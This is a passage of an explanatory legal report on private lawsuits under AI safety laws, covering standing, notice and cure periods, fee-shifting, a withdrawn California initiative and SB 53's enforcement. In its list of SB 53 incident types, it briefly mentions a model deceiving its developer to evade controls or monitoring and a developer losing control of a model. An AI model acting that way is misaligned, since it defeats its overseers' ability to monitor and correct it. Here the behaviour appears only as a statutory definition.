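# Private Rights of Action in AI Safety Regulation: Standing, Notice, Cure Periods and Attorney's Fees

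## What a private right of action is, and how suits are paid for

A private right of action is a statutory right that lets someone other than the government sue over a violation of the law. American environmental, consumer, labor and privacy statutes contain many such rights, and their designs vary. A law on AI safety can include one or leave enforcement entirely to a public office such as the state attorney general, in which case enforcement depends on that office's budget and priorities. If residents, employees or advocacy groups can also sue, the legislature must decide who qualifies, how much warning the company gets, whether it can avoid a suit by fixing the problem, and who pays the lawyers.

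As a running example, suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, releases a new model without publishing the safety report that the law requires. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, is a law of this kind. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release reports on their models.

### Who could act

The attorney general could sue without showing that the missing report hurt anybody, because the office acts for the state. The usual remedy is a civil penalty, a sum that a lawbreaker pays as a sanction, normally to the government. Under SB 53, *California § 22757.15* (California Legislature, 2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and allows it to be recovered in an action "brought only by the Attorney General". A clause that reserves enforcement to one public office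 is called an exclusive enforcement clause.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a suit alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). But an outsider who believes that a developer has broken SB 53 can neither compel the attorney general's office to act nor find out whether it is investigating. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the attorney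 general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Even if the Midas Project was right about the framework, SB 53 gave it no way to take the dispute to court.

A user harmed by the model would want damages, money to compensate for a loss. That user clearly has a stake in the case but would find it difficult to win. If criminals used the model to break into a small business, the owner would have to connect the loss to the missing report, and the break-in might well have happened even with the report online. Legislatures sometimes spare plaintiffs this difficulty by providing statutory damages, a sum set by law for each violation, which the defendant owes without proof of loss. For example, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a consumer recover between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation.

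An employee may be the first person outside management to know that the report does not exist. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists a private right of action under SB 53 for whistleblowers whose rights a developer violates. An engineer fired for raising the alarm could therefore sue over the dismissal, but that is different from suing to get the report published.

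An advocacy group would want to bring this suit. The group has lost no money and asks for none. It wants injunctive relief, a court order to do something or stop doing it (here, to publish), or declaratory relief, a court's binding statement of what the law requires of the parties. Lawyers call this a public-interest suit. Its purpose is to make the company obey the law for everyone's benefit, not to compensate the plaintiff. To bring one, the group needs a law that lets it sue and standing.

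### Standing in federal and state courts

Standing is the connection to a violation that a plaintiff must show before a court will hear the case. In federal court, Article III of the US Constitution requires at least a concrete harm that the defendant caused and that a court order can remedy. A group whose only complaint is that a company broke the law will usually lack standing there, even if Congress has given it a right to sue.

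Article III does not bind state courts, and many of them hear cases that a federal court would turn away. California's constitution has no equivalent limit, as the California Supreme Court noted in *Weatherford v. City of San Rafael* (2017). Cherrity Weatherford sued a city and a county over how they impounded cars, although neither had impounded hers. She sued under a statute that lets local taxpayers challenge illegal public spending. The lower courts dismissed the case because she paid no property tax. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that other taxes the locality had assessed on her were enough to let her sue.

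California judges still generally expect a plaintiff to have some personal interest in the case, and when a statute creates the claim, its wording and purpose determine what interest is enough. Courts disagree about this, which matters for suits over unpublished safety reports, because the public's loss in those cases is information. Terry Askins applied for a job with a trucking company and later complained that its background-check forms did not meet the Fair Credit Reporting Act's disclosure rules. In *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc.*, the California Court of Appeal held in June 2026 that Askins needed no injury beyond the violation itself, since Congress had provided for statutory damages without proof of loss.

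Other panels of the same court have required a concrete injury under the same act. In *Muha v. Experian Information Solutions*, as summarized by Justia, the plaintiffs persuaded a federal court to return their case to state court because they lacked Article III standing, then lost in state court because they had no injury. *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement*, by the employment lawyers Fliegel and Simons (2026), describes *Askins* as deepening the split. The state's Supreme Court has not yet resolved it. The law firm Horvitz & Levy reported that the court declined to review a similar ruling against Wal-Mart that required no injury, though two justices voted to take the case. Anyone drafting a law to let groups sue over unpublished reports would be wise to state explicitly that the groups need not show injury.

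### Notice and cure

Many statutes require a private plaintiff to send the company, and sometimes the government as well, a written warning a set number of days before suing. This is called pre-suit notice. A cure period is a set time in which the company can correct the violation and so avoid a suit or penalty. One letter can start both the notice period and the cure period, which is probably why people confuse the two, but a legislature can enact either one alone.

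Under a law that requires 60 days' notice but gives no right to cure, a developer can be sued even after it fixes a violation. If a group notifies a developer on March 1 that a required report is missing, and the developer publishes it on April 10, the group may still sue on April 30 over the weeks without a report. An injunction would be of little use by then, but the group can ask for penalties if the statute lets private plaintiffs seek them. The notice period gives the developer time to negotiate and the attorney general time to take up the case. If the law also had a 60-day cure period, publishing the report on April 10 would prevent the suit.

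A right to cure weakens deterrence most where the violation is easy to repair. A developer could skip a required report, wait for a notice letter, and publish just before the cure period ends, and it would spend no more than a competitor that published on time. For other violations, it is unclear what would count as a cure. A company can correct a false statement about its safety testing, but people will already have relied on it, so the statute has to specify whether a correction is enough.

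### Who pays the lawyers

A suit over a missing report yields no damages to pay a lawyer with, so whether anyone files it may depend on the rule for legal fees. The default in the United States is the American rule, under which each side pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Federal courts depart from it only where Congress has expressly authorized them to. The U.S. Supreme Court traced this position back to 1796 in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025).

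Legislatures change the default through fee-shifting. Under one-way fee-shifting, a losing defendant pays the plaintiff's lawyers, but a losing plaintiff does not pay the defendant's. Under two-way fee-shifting, the loser pays the winner's lawyers. California applies a two-way rule to contracts. If a contract awards fees to only one party, the law gives the other party the same right.

Courts usually base fee awards on the lodestar, which is the reasonable number of hours worked multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate. If a group's lawyers spend 300 hours on a case and comparable work is billed at $600 an hour, the lodestar is $180,000. If the judge finds that 50 of those hours duplicated other work, it falls to $150,000. California courts may then raise the figure, for example to reward lawyers for the risk of going unpaid.

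Suppose the judge accepts all 300 hours, the group owes its lawyers $180,000, and the developer spends $500,000 on its defense. The group's legal bill then depends on the rule as follows.

| Fee rule | Group wins | Group loses | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rule | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| One-way fee-shifting | $0 | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| Two-way fee-shifting | $0 | $680,000 | $340,000 |

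On these figures, a group would need roughly a 74 percent chance of winning before two-way fee-shifting cost it less, on average, than the American rule. Even then, the lower average would be little help to a small nonprofit that could not survive losing once and paying both sides' fees.

California has a general exception to the American rule for suits that serve the public, which lawyers call the private attorney general doctrine. Under the California Legislature's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1021.5*, a court may award fees when all of the following hold:

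- The party asking for fees was successful in a lawsuit.
- The lawsuit resulted in the enforcement of an important right affecting the public interest.
- It conferred a significant benefit, financial or otherwise, on the general public or a large class of people.
- The necessity and financial burden of private enforcement make an award appropriate.
- In the interest of justice, the fees should not come out of whatever money the plaintiff recovered.

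A group that forced a developer to publish its safety report would have a good argument on most of these, because the public would get the report and there would be no recovery from which to pay the fees. The developer would probably contest necessity, especially if the attorney general had already opened an inquiry. In judging necessity, courts also consider whether the plaintiff tried to resolve the matter before suing, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Vasquez v. State of California*. The section does not let the attorney general collect fees from a private company. It also does not create a right to sue, which a plaintiff has to find in another law.

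### When the company gives in before judgment

Suppose the group sues and the developer publishes the report a week before the judge would have ruled. The case is then moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide, and the group has the report but no judgment. Whether the group was "successful" depends on the catalyst theory, the rule that a plaintiff can recover fees when the suit made the defendant change course without a judgment.

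Most federal appeals courts accepted the theory until the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *Buckhannon Board and Care Home, Inc. v. West Virginia* (2001). A care home company had challenged a state rule that residents must be able to escape dangers such as fire without help. The legislature repealed the rule while the case was pending, the trial court dismissed the case as moot, and the company asked for its fees. Federal fee statutes commonly award fees to the "prevailing party", which the justices, by five votes to four, read as a technical term. A party prevails if it obtains a judgment or a settlement that a court has turned into an order, but not if the defendant changes its conduct voluntarily.

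The plaintiffs had warned that, without the catalyst theory, defendants would fight until the last moment, then give in and leave the plaintiffs to pay their own lawyers. Chief Justice Rehnquist called this speculative, noting that nobody had shown a fall in lawsuits in the one federal circuit that had already dropped the theory. He added that the risk exists only when the plaintiff seeks no damages, because a damages claim survives even if the defendant changes its conduct. The risk therefore remains for a group that seeks only an order to publish a report. Justice Scalia worried that the catalyst theory would reward lawyers for nuisance suits in which defendants give in only because litigation is expensive.

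The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Lackey*. Virginia drivers had won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, against a law suspending the licenses of people with unpaid court fines. Virginia then repealed the law, and the Court held, 7–2, that the drivers could not recover attorney's fees because no court had finally decided their claims. Congress can still write a fee statute differently. The director of Tulane's environmental law clinic argued in *Fee Shifting After Buckhannon* that the catalyst theory should still apply under federal statutes that do not use the words "prevailing party".

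The California Supreme Court kept the catalyst theory in *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), a case about a pickup truck that the manufacturer had marketed as able to tow 6,400 pounds when it could tow only 2,000. Buyers sued on August 23, 1999. On September 10 the company offered every buyer a repurchase or replacement, and the trial court dismissed the suit as moot. But it still awarded the buyers' lawyers $762,830, on a lodestar of $329,620, after finding that the company's denial of any link between the suit and the offer was "largely a transparent fabrication".

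The company also argued that the suit was unnecessary because a district attorney and the state attorney general were already making inquiries. The trial judge disagreed because the agencies had filed nothing when the buyers sued, and they sought nothing for people who already owned the trucks. The agencies eventually settled for a $75,000 fine and a promise not to repeat the error, while the company's offers to buyers were worth more than $15 million. This comparison somewhat overstates what the private suit achieved, because the company had been repurchasing trucks case by case before anyone sued, and it knew of the agencies' deadline when it made the general offer.

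By four votes to three, the California Supreme Court upheld the catalyst theory but attached conditions. A trial judge must now work through these questions before awarding fees:

1. Was the lawsuit a substantial cause of the defendant's change, and did the change deliver the main thing the plaintiff sought?
2. Did the lawsuit have merit? The judge looks at the facts as well as the pleadings, and must be satisfied that the suit was not "frivolous, unreasonable or groundless".
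3. Did the plaintiff make a reasonable attempt to settle before suing? Long negotiations are unnecessary, but the plaintiff must at least tell the defendant what is wrong and what would put it right, and allow a reasonable time to do it.

The Supreme Court sent the award back for reconsideration because the trial judge had not considered the suit's merit or prior settlement efforts. The merit test is meant to address Scalia's worry, though the majority admitted that it could not measure how often either side abuses either rule. The settlement condition resembles pre-suit notice with a chance to cure, but it governs only fees, so a plaintiff who sues without warning can still pursue the case but loses the claim to catalyst fees.

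The two rules can produce opposite results in a single case. In a companion case to *Graham*, plaintiffs had won fees from a city under both federal and state law before *Buckhannon* was decided. After that decision, the federal trial judge withdrew the federal-law award but upheld the whole sum under California law (California Supreme Court, 2004). A group suing under a California AI statute would therefore be more likely to recover its attorney's fees than one suing under a federal statute with the usual "prevailing party" wording.

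Neither rule lets a group recover its legal fees if a notice letter gets the developer to comply before anyone sues. The California Supreme Court read "party" in section 1021.5 to mean a party to a lawsuit, so a court cannot award fees if nobody has filed one, and Justice Scalia made the same point about the federal statutes. If a group's lawyers spend 60 hours at $600 an hour establishing that a report is missing and drafting the notice, and the developer publishes the report within the cure period, the group must pay the $36,000 itself. A legislature that wants outside groups to do this work would have to provide for their costs separately.

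## The California initiative that would have let residents, employees and advocacy groups sue

In December 2025 Alexander Oldham, a San Francisco Bay Area resident, proposed a California ballot initiative that would have let outsiders sue frontier developers for breaking safety rules. SB 53 does not allow such suits. A ballot initiative is a proposed law that goes to a statewide vote if its sponsor collects enough signatures. Oldham withdrew his in February 2026. Its private enforcement clause is still worth studying because it combines a right to sue, pre-suit notice, a cure period and one-way fee-shifting in fewer than 40 words, and leaves gaps that anyone drafting a similar clause will have to address.

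### Filing and withdrawal

Oldham filed the measure, Initiative 25-0034, on December 1, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. He filed a sister measure, Initiative 25-0033, the same day. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) lists three others from that autumn, two of them about chatbots and children. On January 5, Oldham amended Initiative 25-0034 and renamed it the California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act. The attorney general issued an official title and summary on February 4, which allowed Oldham to start gathering signatures.

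Oldham needed 546,651 signatures by August 3, according to the California Secretary of State, and needed them sooner to reach the November 2026 ballot. California campaigns spent an average of $15.08 per required signature in 2024, according to Ballotpedia. At that price, Oldham would have needed about $8.2 million.

Most of what is known about the measure's backing comes from an interview Oldham gave to Politico, which SFist relayed in *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). Oldham had worked for years in a family boat-chartering business and had never run a campaign. He said he wrote both measures himself, using chatbots for help with the legal details, and only wanted to raise awareness. OpenAI looked into his background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at its rival Anthropic, and that his mother had invested with an entrepreneur who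 lost a trademark case against OpenAI. The company asked the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign watchdog, to investigate.

Oldham called the Anthropic connection a coincidence and said that he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years. Anthropic said it had no part in the measures and opposed them. The connections that SFist describes do not show that anyone paid for the measures. The draft is polished enough to explain the suspicion, since it runs to 28 pages and borrows tests that courts use for conditions on building permits, but a chatbot could have supplied those tests. Oldham told Politico that he withdrew "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". County election officials received the formal notice, Hackeling's *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (2026), on February 26.

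The episode therefore gives no evidence of how voters feel about private suits against AI companies. Many people signing a petition would not have known that the measure allowed such suits. The official summary, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), covers the new regulator and the companies' duties but leaves out private enforcement.

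### The commission and its penalties

Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026) is mostly about that regulator, a seven-member AI Safety Commission. Each large frontier developer with substantial research in California would have had to register with the commission and keep a "Protection Plan" covering five kinds of harm, from lost jobs to loss of human control over AI. The commission would have certified companies that followed the industry's best practices.

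Certification mattered most when a company wanted to make its AI substantially more capable or deploy it much more widely, which Oldham called a "Capability Expansion". A certified company would have had to give 14 days' notice before going ahead. An uncertified one would have had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could have delayed it for up to 180 days, but only if a certified competitor had shown that better protection was feasible. In an emergency, the commission could have stopped any company immediately, at first for 14 days. The California Legislative Analyst's Office, in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), estimated that the initiative would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties on the companies would generally have covered.

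The commission could have imposed these maximum civil penalties:

| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Expanding in breach of a delay or emergency order | 20% of California revenue during the violation |
| Materially breaching a Protection Plan or certification conditions | 15% of California revenue during the violation |
| Materially misleading the commission | 10% of California revenue |
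| Failing to file a required report | $50,000 per day |
| Other violations | $50 million |

Executives who knowingly authorized a violation, or failed to prevent one, would have faced personal penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The most serious willful acts, such as defying an emergency order and creating a substantial risk of catastrophe, would have been felonies.

### Section 7(d), phrase by phrase

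Section 7(d) would have let three classes of plaintiff sue, the first being "California residents". A resident would have needed no contract with the company and, on a natural reading, no injury. But Oldham did not state that injury was unnecessary, and California's appeals courts disagree about when a statute removes that requirement, so a developer would probably have contested the point.

The wording of the second class, "Frontier AI Company employees", does not require the employee to live in California or work for the company being sued, so an engineer at one developer could apparently have sued another. The list omits former employees and contractors, although those who lived in California could have sued as residents. Oldham did not define the third class, "public-interest organizations", so a group formed a week before suing, or one funded by a competitor, might have qualified.

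All three could ask only for declaratory or injunctive relief, not damages, and only the commission could seek the penalties in the table. An employee with inside evidence would have had a strong financial reason to take it to the commission instead of to court. Under section 7(e), a whistleblower whose original information led to penalties above $1 million would have received 15 to 25 percent of the money collected, or $7.5 million to $12.5 million on a $50 million penalty. The same employee would have gained nothing personally from winning an injunction.

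The suit also had to concern "ongoing violations", a limit that has caused much litigation in environmental law. A missing report is an easy case, since the violation continues until the company files the report. It is harder to decide whether a missing notice qualifies. If a developer expanded a system without giving the required 45 days' notice, a court could find that the violation ended on the day of the expansion, or that it continues for as long as the expanded system runs.

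Before suing, a plaintiff would have had to give notice and wait out a 30-day cure period. A developer that filed a missing report within that time would have prevented the suit. The cure period applied only to private suits, so the commission could still have charged the developer up to $50,000 for each day the report was late. That would have made it riskier to wait for a notice before complying, provided that the commission noticed late reports. Oldham made no exception for emergencies, so even a resident who learned of an imminent danger would have had to wait 30 days.

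The clause ends by providing that prevailing plaintiffs "recover reasonable attorney's fees". This is one-way fee-shifting, and the wording suggests that a judge would have had to award them. Unlike section 1021.5, the clause does not make fees depend on public benefit or on whether private enforcement was necessary.

### What Oldham left open

Several procedural questions have no answer in the draft:

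- Who must receive the notice, and what must it contain? The company presumably gets it. If the commission does not, it may first hear of the violation when the suit begins, too late to act in the group's place.
- Who judges a cure? When the commission had delayed an expansion, it was also to decide, within 30 days, whether the company had fixed the problem. Oldham gave nobody that task for private suits, so a judge would have decided after the group had sued. A group that wrongly dismissed a repair as inadequate would have paid for a lawsuit it was bound to lose.
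- What if the violation recurs? Read literally, the clause gives the company a new notice and another 30 days every time. A developer could have missed the deadline for its annual plan update year after year and cured the violation whenever someone complained.
- Does a commission case block a private one? Some laws have a diligent-prosecution bar, which stops a private suit when the government is already pursuing the same violation in court. Oldham included none. A resident could even have asked a judge to find a Protection Plan inadequate after the commission had certified it, and it is unclear how much weight the judge should have given the certificate.

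The commission might have settled some of this by regulation, although private suits are not among the ten subjects Oldham told it to make rules on. The legislature could have amended the law by a two-thirds vote of each house, but any change that weakened enforcement would have needed the voters' approval. Companies and advocacy groups could easily have disagreed about whether a rule requiring more detailed notices, for example, clarified the law or weakened enforcement.

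Outsiders would also have struggled to find violations. Protection Plans would have been public except for trade secrets, but Oldham made no similar promise about expansion notices, the companies' own assessments of harm, or audit results. Commission staff who disclosed confidential business information without authority would have faced up to a year in jail. An advocacy group could have done little more than compare a company's public plan with its visible conduct.

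The Midas Project relied on public documents when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and the dispute shows how much an outsider can establish from them. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. But the disagreement was also about whether the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for that and relied on proxies. The Midas Project could only point out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. Employees might have known more, which is a good reason to let them sue too.

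The hardest problem with the cure period is a violation that cannot be undone. Until the commission wrote its own criteria, a Capability Expansion would have included training a system with more than 10^26 computing operations, or with 50 percent more than the company's previous best system, whichever was lower. If an uncertified developer started such a training run without notice and a resident sent a letter, the developer could not comply in time by starting over, because a new run would require 45 days' notice and the cure period is 30 days. If pausing the run counts as a cure, the developer keeps the partly trained model and whatever it has learned. If the run finishes within the 30 days, the developer can argue that no violation is ongoing. Deleting the model would come closest to a real cure, but the draft does not require it. A drafter could avoid the problem by listing violations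 that have no cure period and letting plaintiffs seek an immediate order to stop.

### What a suit would cost the plaintiff

Even a group that found a clear violation would have had to consider the cost. Let I be the cost of investigating before the notice, L the cost of litigating, q the chance that the company cures, and p the chance that the group wins if it sues. Let m be a multiplier that a court may apply to the fee award, with m = 1 meaning the plain lodestar. Assume that the court accepts all the hours, including those from the investigation. The group's average financial result is then:

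−I + (1 − q) × (p × m × (I + L) − L)

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates from real cases. The group spends $60,000 on its investigation. There is a 60 percent chance that the company cures the violation, which ends the matter without reimbursing the group. Otherwise the group sues and spends another $600,000. It then has a 70 percent chance of winning and recovering the full $660,000, so its average award is $462,000, or $138,000 less than the litigation cost. Because the group sues only 40 percent of the time, this shortfall averages $55,200 across all cases. Including the investigation, the group loses $115,200 on average.

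Without a multiplier, a stronger case would reduce the group's average loss but not eliminate it. Even if the group were certain to win every suit, it would recover all its costs when it sued but nothing when the company cured, so its average loss would be q × I, or $36,000.

The group breaks even when m is about 1.62. Without a cure period it would need 1/p, or about 1.43, to make up for the cases it loses. The rest pays for investigations that end in a cure. The required multiplier rises quickly as cures become more common:

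| Chance of cure | 50% chance of winning | 70% chance of winning | 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cure period | 2.00 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 2.27 | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| 80% | 2.73 | 1.95 | 1.52 |
| 90% | 3.64 | 2.60 | 2.02 |

The chance of a cure and the chance of winning are probably linked. A company is most likely to cure when the violation is obvious and cheap to fix, and those are the suits the group would most likely have won, so the cases that reach a judge would tend to be the doubtful ones. If the chance of winning falls from 70 to 50 percent, the average loss grows to $168,000.

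A donor might still think the money well spent, since ten such notices would end 8.8 violations on average, six by cure and 2.8 by winning in court, at a net cost of about $131,000 per violation. A law firm that depends on its fees could not sustain that loss. Requiring a company that cures to pay for the investigation would reduce the average loss per notice to $79,200 and bring the break-even multiplier back to 1.43. The group would still need courts to award more than the lodestar to break even.

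### Multipliers for risk

California courts may increase the lodestar to account for the risk that a lawyer will not be paid. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Ketchum v. Moses* (2001). Moses, a tenant, had reported his building's code violations to the authorities, and his landlord sued him for it. Moses had the claim struck out under a law against suits that punish people for speaking on public issues. That law entitles a successful defendant to fees. His lawyer had agreed to be paid only if Moses won, and the trial judge calculated a lodestar of $70,106 and doubled it, partly because of that risk.

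The California Supreme Court unanimously held that a judge may increase a fee to reflect the lawyer's risk of not being paid. It reasoned that a lawyer who is paid only after winning provides both a service and, in effect, a loan that the client repays only on success. A lawyer who receives the ordinary hourly rate for this earns less than the market price and will prefer clients who pay win or lose. The court still set aside the award because the trial judge had miscalculated it. It noted that it had already applied the same principles to section 1021.5, and that appeals courts had used them under many other fee statutes. These principles would probably have governed Oldham's clause too.

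Federal courts may not increase fees under the usual fee statutes because lawyers risked going unpaid. Ernest Dague owned land beside a landfill run by the city of Burlington, Vermont, and sued the city under two environmental laws. He won, and the trial judge added 25 percent to a lodestar of $198,027.50 for that risk. In *Burlington v. Dague* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court struck out the increase by six votes to three.

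Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that a difficult case already produces a larger lodestar because it takes more hours or a more expensive lawyer. Paying extra because a claim is weak would be worse, he argued. A lawyer paid only the lodestar would prefer a claim with an 80 percent chance of success to one with a 20 percent chance. If courts compensated fully for risk, they would multiply the fee by 1.25 for the stronger claim and by 5 for the weaker one, and the lawyer would have no reason to prefer the stronger claim.

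California avoids that result by compensating for the risk of contingency cases as a class, instead of the odds in each one. If every winner in the example received the same multiplier of 1.62, a group with a 20 percent chance of winning would still lose about $214,000 on average, while one with an 80 percent chance would gain about $43,000, so groups would still have a reason to choose strong cases. Scalia objected that such a system overpays lawyers whose cases are better than average, as the $43,000 gain illustrates. Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that without some increase, lawyers would avoid these statutes, because even the weakest case with guaranteed pay is worth more per hour than the strongest case without it. He added that many of the plaintiffs Congress wanted to help can neither pay by the hour nor offer a share of damages. His argument fits advocacy groups suing under section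 7(d) well, because they could never have offered such a share.

California's rule does not guarantee the group 1.62. Lawyers who gave evidence for Moses said that the local market paid two to four times normal rates for work at risk, and a multiplier of 2 would turn the group's average loss into a gain of $69,600. Actual awards vary:

- An appeals court upheld multipliers of 1.4 to 1.6 in an employment case, as *FEHA*, a post on a blog about California fee awards, reported. Even the top of that range would leave the group about $4,000 short.
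- A trial judge refused any multiplier on a lodestar of about $6.76 million in a harassment case against the Ralphs grocery chain, according to *Trial Court Correctly Denied A Multiplier In Sexual Harassment Case*, from the same blog.
- In *Cates v. Chiang*, an appeals court refused a multiplier for time spent arguing about the fee itself, since that work carried no comparable risk. If $60,000 of the group's litigation costs were of this kind, it would need a multiplier of about 1.69 on the rest.

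Under *Ketchum* a judge may add a multiplier but is not required to, as a federal court noted in *Orr v. Cal. Highway Patrol* (2015). The appellate lawyer Norman Pine argues in *Practice Guide* that *Ketchum* makes a multiplier nearly mandatory in contingency cases, but he says a number of judges refuse one almost routinely. A group deciding whether to investigate could not count on getting a multiplier.

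A court probably would not include the cost of cured cases, either. *Ketchum* supports paying for the risk of losing, which accounts for 1.43 of the group's 1.62. A developer would object that the remainder makes it pay for investigations of other companies. A legislature that wants fee awards to cover those investigations should say so in the statute.

### The sister measure

Oldham's Initiative 25-0033 used damages, another way to pay for private enforcement. It would have covered AI companies organized as nonprofits or public benefit corporations, which are businesses that commit to a public purpose alongside profit. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits* (2026) describes a second commission, within the California Department of Justice, whose approval these companies would have needed before substantially expanding their AI systems.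 Oldham withdrew both measures together.

The initiative would have let a "broad group of individuals" sue over violations, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office in *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026). The remedies included damages between a fixed minimum and maximum. If plaintiffs could collect the minimum without proving a loss, the minimum would have worked like statutory damages. In the example, paying the group about $411,000 if it won would have the same effect as the 1.62 multiplier, without depending on a judge's view of risk. But the minimum could also have attracted plaintiffs more interested in money than in AI safety, especially if many of them could each claim it for the same violation.

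The two measures also gave companies different incentives to fix violations. Under Initiative 25-0034, the highest penalty was a share of the California revenue earned during the violation. Under Initiative 25-0033, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, penalties started at 5 percent of annual gross revenue and could reach 100 percent if the violation went uncured long enough. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would have faced a penalty of $500 million at first and up to $10 billion later. Executives faced up to $10 million per violation, ten times the figure in Initiative 25-0034. A company that received a complaint would have had strong reason to fix an obvious violation quickly. Where the law was unclear, it might have given in to a weak claim because the penalty for losing was so high.

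## Frontier AI laws that only an attorney general can enforce

California had only recently enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, when Oldham filed his initiative in December 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted their own. All three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law took effect first, so most evidence about public enforcement comes from California.

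### The enforcement clauses

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document, or produces one that does not comply
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its own safety framework
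- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own framework

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, autonomously committing a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading human control.

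The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The legislature did not say how to count violations, so a report that is 90 days late might be one violation or 90. It also gave smaller frontier developers several duties without attaching a penalty to them:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has the duty | Who can owe the penalty |
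|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Large developers |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | Large developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Large developers |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Large developers |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Large developers |

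A developer with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model without the required report and owe nothing under this clause.

The clause in SB 53 that reserves enforcement to the attorney general covers only "a civil penalty described in this section", so an advocacy group could argue that it can still ask a judge for an order to publish. That argument would probably fail, because the California Supreme Court held in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010) that a statute creates a private right of action only if the legislature clearly intended one. In SB 53, the legislature showed that intention only in the whistleblower provisions.

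SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for injunctions, even when the attorney general sues. The whistleblower provisions set out injunctions in detail, so legislators may have left them out of the penalty clause on purpose. The attorney general has to rely on another law to get an injunction, which SB 53 allows by preserving all rights and remedies under existing law. SB 53 also stops cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, could not give its residents a right to sue.

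New York's RAISE Act creates no private right of action. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act, and her office announced in December 2025 that the attorney general would be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

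Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with a bill in Congress. The American Enterprise Institute counted it as enacted by October 2026.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have left enforcement to the attorney general, but with much larger penalties. The final version allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. Amendments in August 2024 had limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Without such harm or threat, the attorney general could only have asked for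 a court order.

Under SB 53, by contrast, the attorney general can seek a penalty before anyone is hurt, but only a small one. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

### What members of the public can do

Under SB 53, anyone may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the company was using the model internally. The office must review reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public, and it has no duty to reply.

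Few of the problems an outsider could notice would qualify. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

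The list does not include a missing safety report or a failure to follow a safety framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of the latter. An outsider with that kind of complaint can only ask the attorney general to act. Other groups have written to the attorney general about matters outside SB 53. ArcaMax reported, for example, that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta's office alleging self-dealing over OpenAI executives' stakes in the chip company Cerebras.

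The public will also learn little about how the state handles reports. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it will contain only anonymized and combined figures. Legislators explained that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of a weakness that attackers could exploit, but a poor one for refusing to say whether anyone is examining a complaint based on published documents, like the Midas Project's.

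### California's suit against OpenAI

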